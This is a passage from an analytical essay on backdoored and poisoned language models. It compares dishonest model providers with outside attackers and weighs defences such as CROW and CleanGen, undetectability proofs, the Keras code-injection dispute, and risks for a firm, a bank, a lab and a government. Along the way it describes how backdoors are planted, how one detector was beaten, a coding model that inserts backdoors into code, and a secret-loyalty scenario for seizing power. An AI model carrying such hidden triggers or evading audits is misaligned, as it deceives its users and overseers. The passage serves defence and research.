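Das and colleagues conclude that more poisoning generally made the attacks stronger, but this depended on the method. Plain fine-tuning did almost nothing at 5% and needed more poisoning to work. Virtual prompt injection, the strongest method on average, was as effective at 5% as at 100%. The builder's extra power made a weak method work, but an outsider with better-written examples and a much smaller share of the data could have done about as well. Making the model more positive hardly worked for either kind of attacker. The lowest average score for any topic was 0.10, probably because Llama was already so positive.

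The team then tried two defences. CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activity changes smoothly from one layer to the next. It weakened most of the backdoors, but left much of the negativity from virtual prompt injection and substantially lowered scores on a general knowledge test. CleanGen runs a clean model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than the clean model does. CleanGen worked better than CROW and barely harmed the model's abilities, but the customer has to keep two models in memory. Increasing the poisoned share did little to help backdoors survive either defence.

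Defences designed for outsiders also worked against a builder in this experiment, but the setup made the defender's job easier in two ways. CleanGen's clean model was the same Llama model that the attacker had started from. A customer would have no such copy if the original publisher were dishonest. The builder also mostly used more poisoned data and rearranged it, and did not try to defeat the two defences. When Hong and colleagues let a dishonest trainer edit image classifiers by hand, many defences failed.

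### Whether an attacker who controls the model has already won

A common objection to research on dishonest providers is that someone who controls the model already has all the power an attacker needs, so we learn little from another successful attack. Google's security policy for TensorFlow, its software for building and running models, comes close to this view. It treats models as programs, so "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code".

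A dispute in 2024 tested the policy. Keras, a popular interface to TensorFlow, allowed models to contain arbitrary Python code, and older versions could run that code when a user loaded the model. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), Google wanted to treat the issue as documented and "therefore not a vulnerability". CERT, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published an advisory anyway. It argued that many users expect a model only to compute predictions, and that they needed a clear reason to upgrade to a version that blocks such code by default.

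Researchers have continued to study attacks that the policy leaves to the user. *My model is malware to you* (2025) describes how someone who shares a model can turn it into malware by misusing TensorFlow's own functions. The policy only assigns responsibility for the risk, and doesn't imply that this kind of research is useless.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that researchers have often made the attacker too clumsy, a different complaint from that of Grosse and colleagues, who think researchers have made the attacker too powerful. They planted several hundred backdoors in language models using fine-tuning that takes little compute, as most papers do, and found that this often damaged the models in ways an ordinary audit would detect. Many of the models became easier to jailbreak, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness changed by between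 −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues argue that only backdoors that would pass an audit are worth defending against, because nobody would deploy the other models.

The case for studying the worst possible provider comes from cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper is about "possible abuses of power by untrusted learners". MIT CSAIL's description of Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's 2026 course, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, presents cryptography as "a playbook for building trust on untrusted platforms". A guarantee against an untrusted provider has to hold whatever the provider does, so one successful attack is enough to show that a proposed test can't provide it.

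In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the security company Semgrep argues that customers can't reliably detect tampering in a model, and calls for independent auditors and records of how each model was made. It cites a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) that secretly added a backdoor to software it compiled and to later versions of itself. Reading the source code wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Semgrep says that experts can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, but can't do the same with a model. That overstates what experts can do with a large or deliberately scrambled program, but models are certainly harder to read.

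Both sides are right about different questions. Google is largely right that TensorFlow shouldn't be expected to run a malicious model safely, since software that runs whatever program it receives can't also guarantee that the program is harmless. Safer default settings still help, as CERT argued. The sceptics are also right that a provider's high attack success rate is almost no evidence of how likely an attack is, because a company that controls the data, the training and the weights can be expected to be able to make its own model misbehave.

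A customer who asks whether a test can replace trust in the provider needs the worst-case results. The bank in the 2022 paper knows that its provider, Snoogle, could cheat, and wants to know whether testing the classifier would reveal it. The proofs settle this for specific kinds of test.

The customer also still has some control, which the claim that the attacker has "already won" leaves out. For instance, the customer can run the model in a sandbox like any other untrusted code, though that won't stop a loan classifier from approving the wrong loan.

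### When the rule about stronger attackers fails

The rule that an attack also works for a stronger attacker, and a defence also holds against a weaker one, is safe only if the two threat models are the same except for the attacker's powers.

A defence that works against an attacker who can edit any weight can fail against one who can only write web pages, because the defender may have different access in the two cases. Suppose an intruder has rewritten some of the weights of a model stored on a company's servers. The company can find the changes by comparing the weights with the publisher's original. If a stranger instead poisoned the publisher's training data through web pages, the comparison finds nothing, because the original contains the backdoor too.

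Access also matters to a simple remedy that Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give for the signature backdoor. The customer writes random bits over the part of each input that carries the signature, which makes the signature invalid. A bank with the weights can look for the signature verifier and see which part of the input it reads. The customer of a hosted service would have to guess which part to overwrite, and could easily destroy information the model needs.

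Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who can read the weights and knows the payload but doesn't have the training data. Two gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. A method that also measured how sharply each word disturbed the weights responsible for refusals recovered the trigger 42% of the time. These results don't apply to a customer who can't read the weights. A developer investigating its own model could do better, because it can also search the training data.

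A proof of undetectability may also fail to carry over because it uses a different honest model. Let $p_N$ be the share of normally trained models that a test flags, $p_U$ the share of honest but unusual models, such as obfuscated ones, and $p_B$ the share of backdoored models. If no efficient test can separate the backdoored models from the unusual ones by more than $\varepsilon$, then

$$p_B-p_N\ \ge\ (p_U-p_N)-\varepsilon.$$

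Suppose a test for obfuscation flags 97% of honest obfuscated models and 2% of normal ones. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the test must also flag about 97% of backdoored models. The harder it is to tell backdoored models from honest obfuscated ones, the more certain it is that a customer who refuses obfuscated models will also refuse backdoored ones. Customers who expect obfuscation should therefore worry about the proof, but those who refuse obfuscated models can take reassurance from it.

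The rule can also fail depending on who supplies the trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025) divides language model backdoors into those the attacker triggers and those ordinary users trigger by accident, for example by mentioning a common word. According to the paper, the victim is usually the model's provider in the first case and the user in the second.

A provider therefore isn't stronger than an outsider in every respect. The publisher of an open-weight model can change every weight, but may have no way to send messages to a copy running on a closed network. That publisher couldn't use a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase in an email, and would need a trigger that comes up in normal work, such as a date, a file path or a topic. A stranger who can email a support desk that uses the model can't change the weights directly, but if they managed to poison the training data, they could send the secret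 phrase whenever they liked.

A trigger that users supply is also easier to come across in testing. A tester would almost never guess a random 22-character password, but anyone who asks the biased Llama model about Joe Biden sets off the payload. It is then hard to prove that somebody planted the negative opinion, since honest training can also produce opinionated answers.

### Four decisions

The table shows how these distinctions apply to four organisations. Each faces a different decision, so a result that matters to one can be irrelevant to another.

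| Organisation | Result that should change its decision | Result that should not |
|---|---|---|
| A firm using a hosted service | Nine of 428 routers inserted malicious code into agents' commands, so the firm should avoid unknown resellers and check commands before running them. | Proofs about testers who read the weights, because the firm can't read them and the operator can interfere without a backdoor. |
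| A bank downloading weights to assess loans | Yan and colleagues reduced one detector's success from 100% to 0% by changing how they trained the backdoor, so a clean scan isn't enough to approve a model. | The 4.7% figure from Grosse and colleagues, which concerns outsiders with direct access to a firm's own data and inputs. |
| A laboratory training on web text | About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size tested, so a huge dataset doesn't make a small number of poisoned pages harmless. | The results of Das and colleagues with at least a third of the data poisoned, because no web author supplies that much. |
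| A government buying a foreign model | *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* demonstrates an open model that inserts backdoors into code it writes, so the government should review that code even if the model runs offline. | Semgrep's observation that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models, because a well-targeted backdoor would probably stay hidden. |

If the operator ran the service in attested hardware and let an independent auditor inspect the weights, proofs about what an auditor can detect would become relevant to the firm's choice of supplier.

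A scan is still worth running because it costs the bank little, but a clean result doesn't justify relaxing other controls, such as having an employee review large loans.

The laboratory has to consider its own staff as well as strangers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note, describes an attacker who gives an advanced AI system a secret loyalty so that it later helps them seize power. An employee who can edit the fine-tuning data could poison a much larger share of it than any web author could, so the higher shares that Das and colleagues tested become relevant again. A filter on web pages wouldn't catch such an employee, so the laboratory would need records of who changed which data and a rule that a second employee must approve changes.

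A government that runs a model without an internet connection stops it from sending files to its maker, but not from writing flawed code. Isolation also can't block a trigger that the government's own programmers supply, such as the name of a ministry in a file. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents "BadSeek", a coding model built after the release of DeepSeek-R1 to challenge the belief that isolation makes a model safe.

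Buying from a domestic company might not solve the problem. Semgrep argues that customers should worry about every model whose history they can't trace, whatever country it comes from. A domestic supplier may have built its model on foreign weights, and fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Before it pays more for a domestic model, the government should ask which base model the supplier used and where the training data came from.
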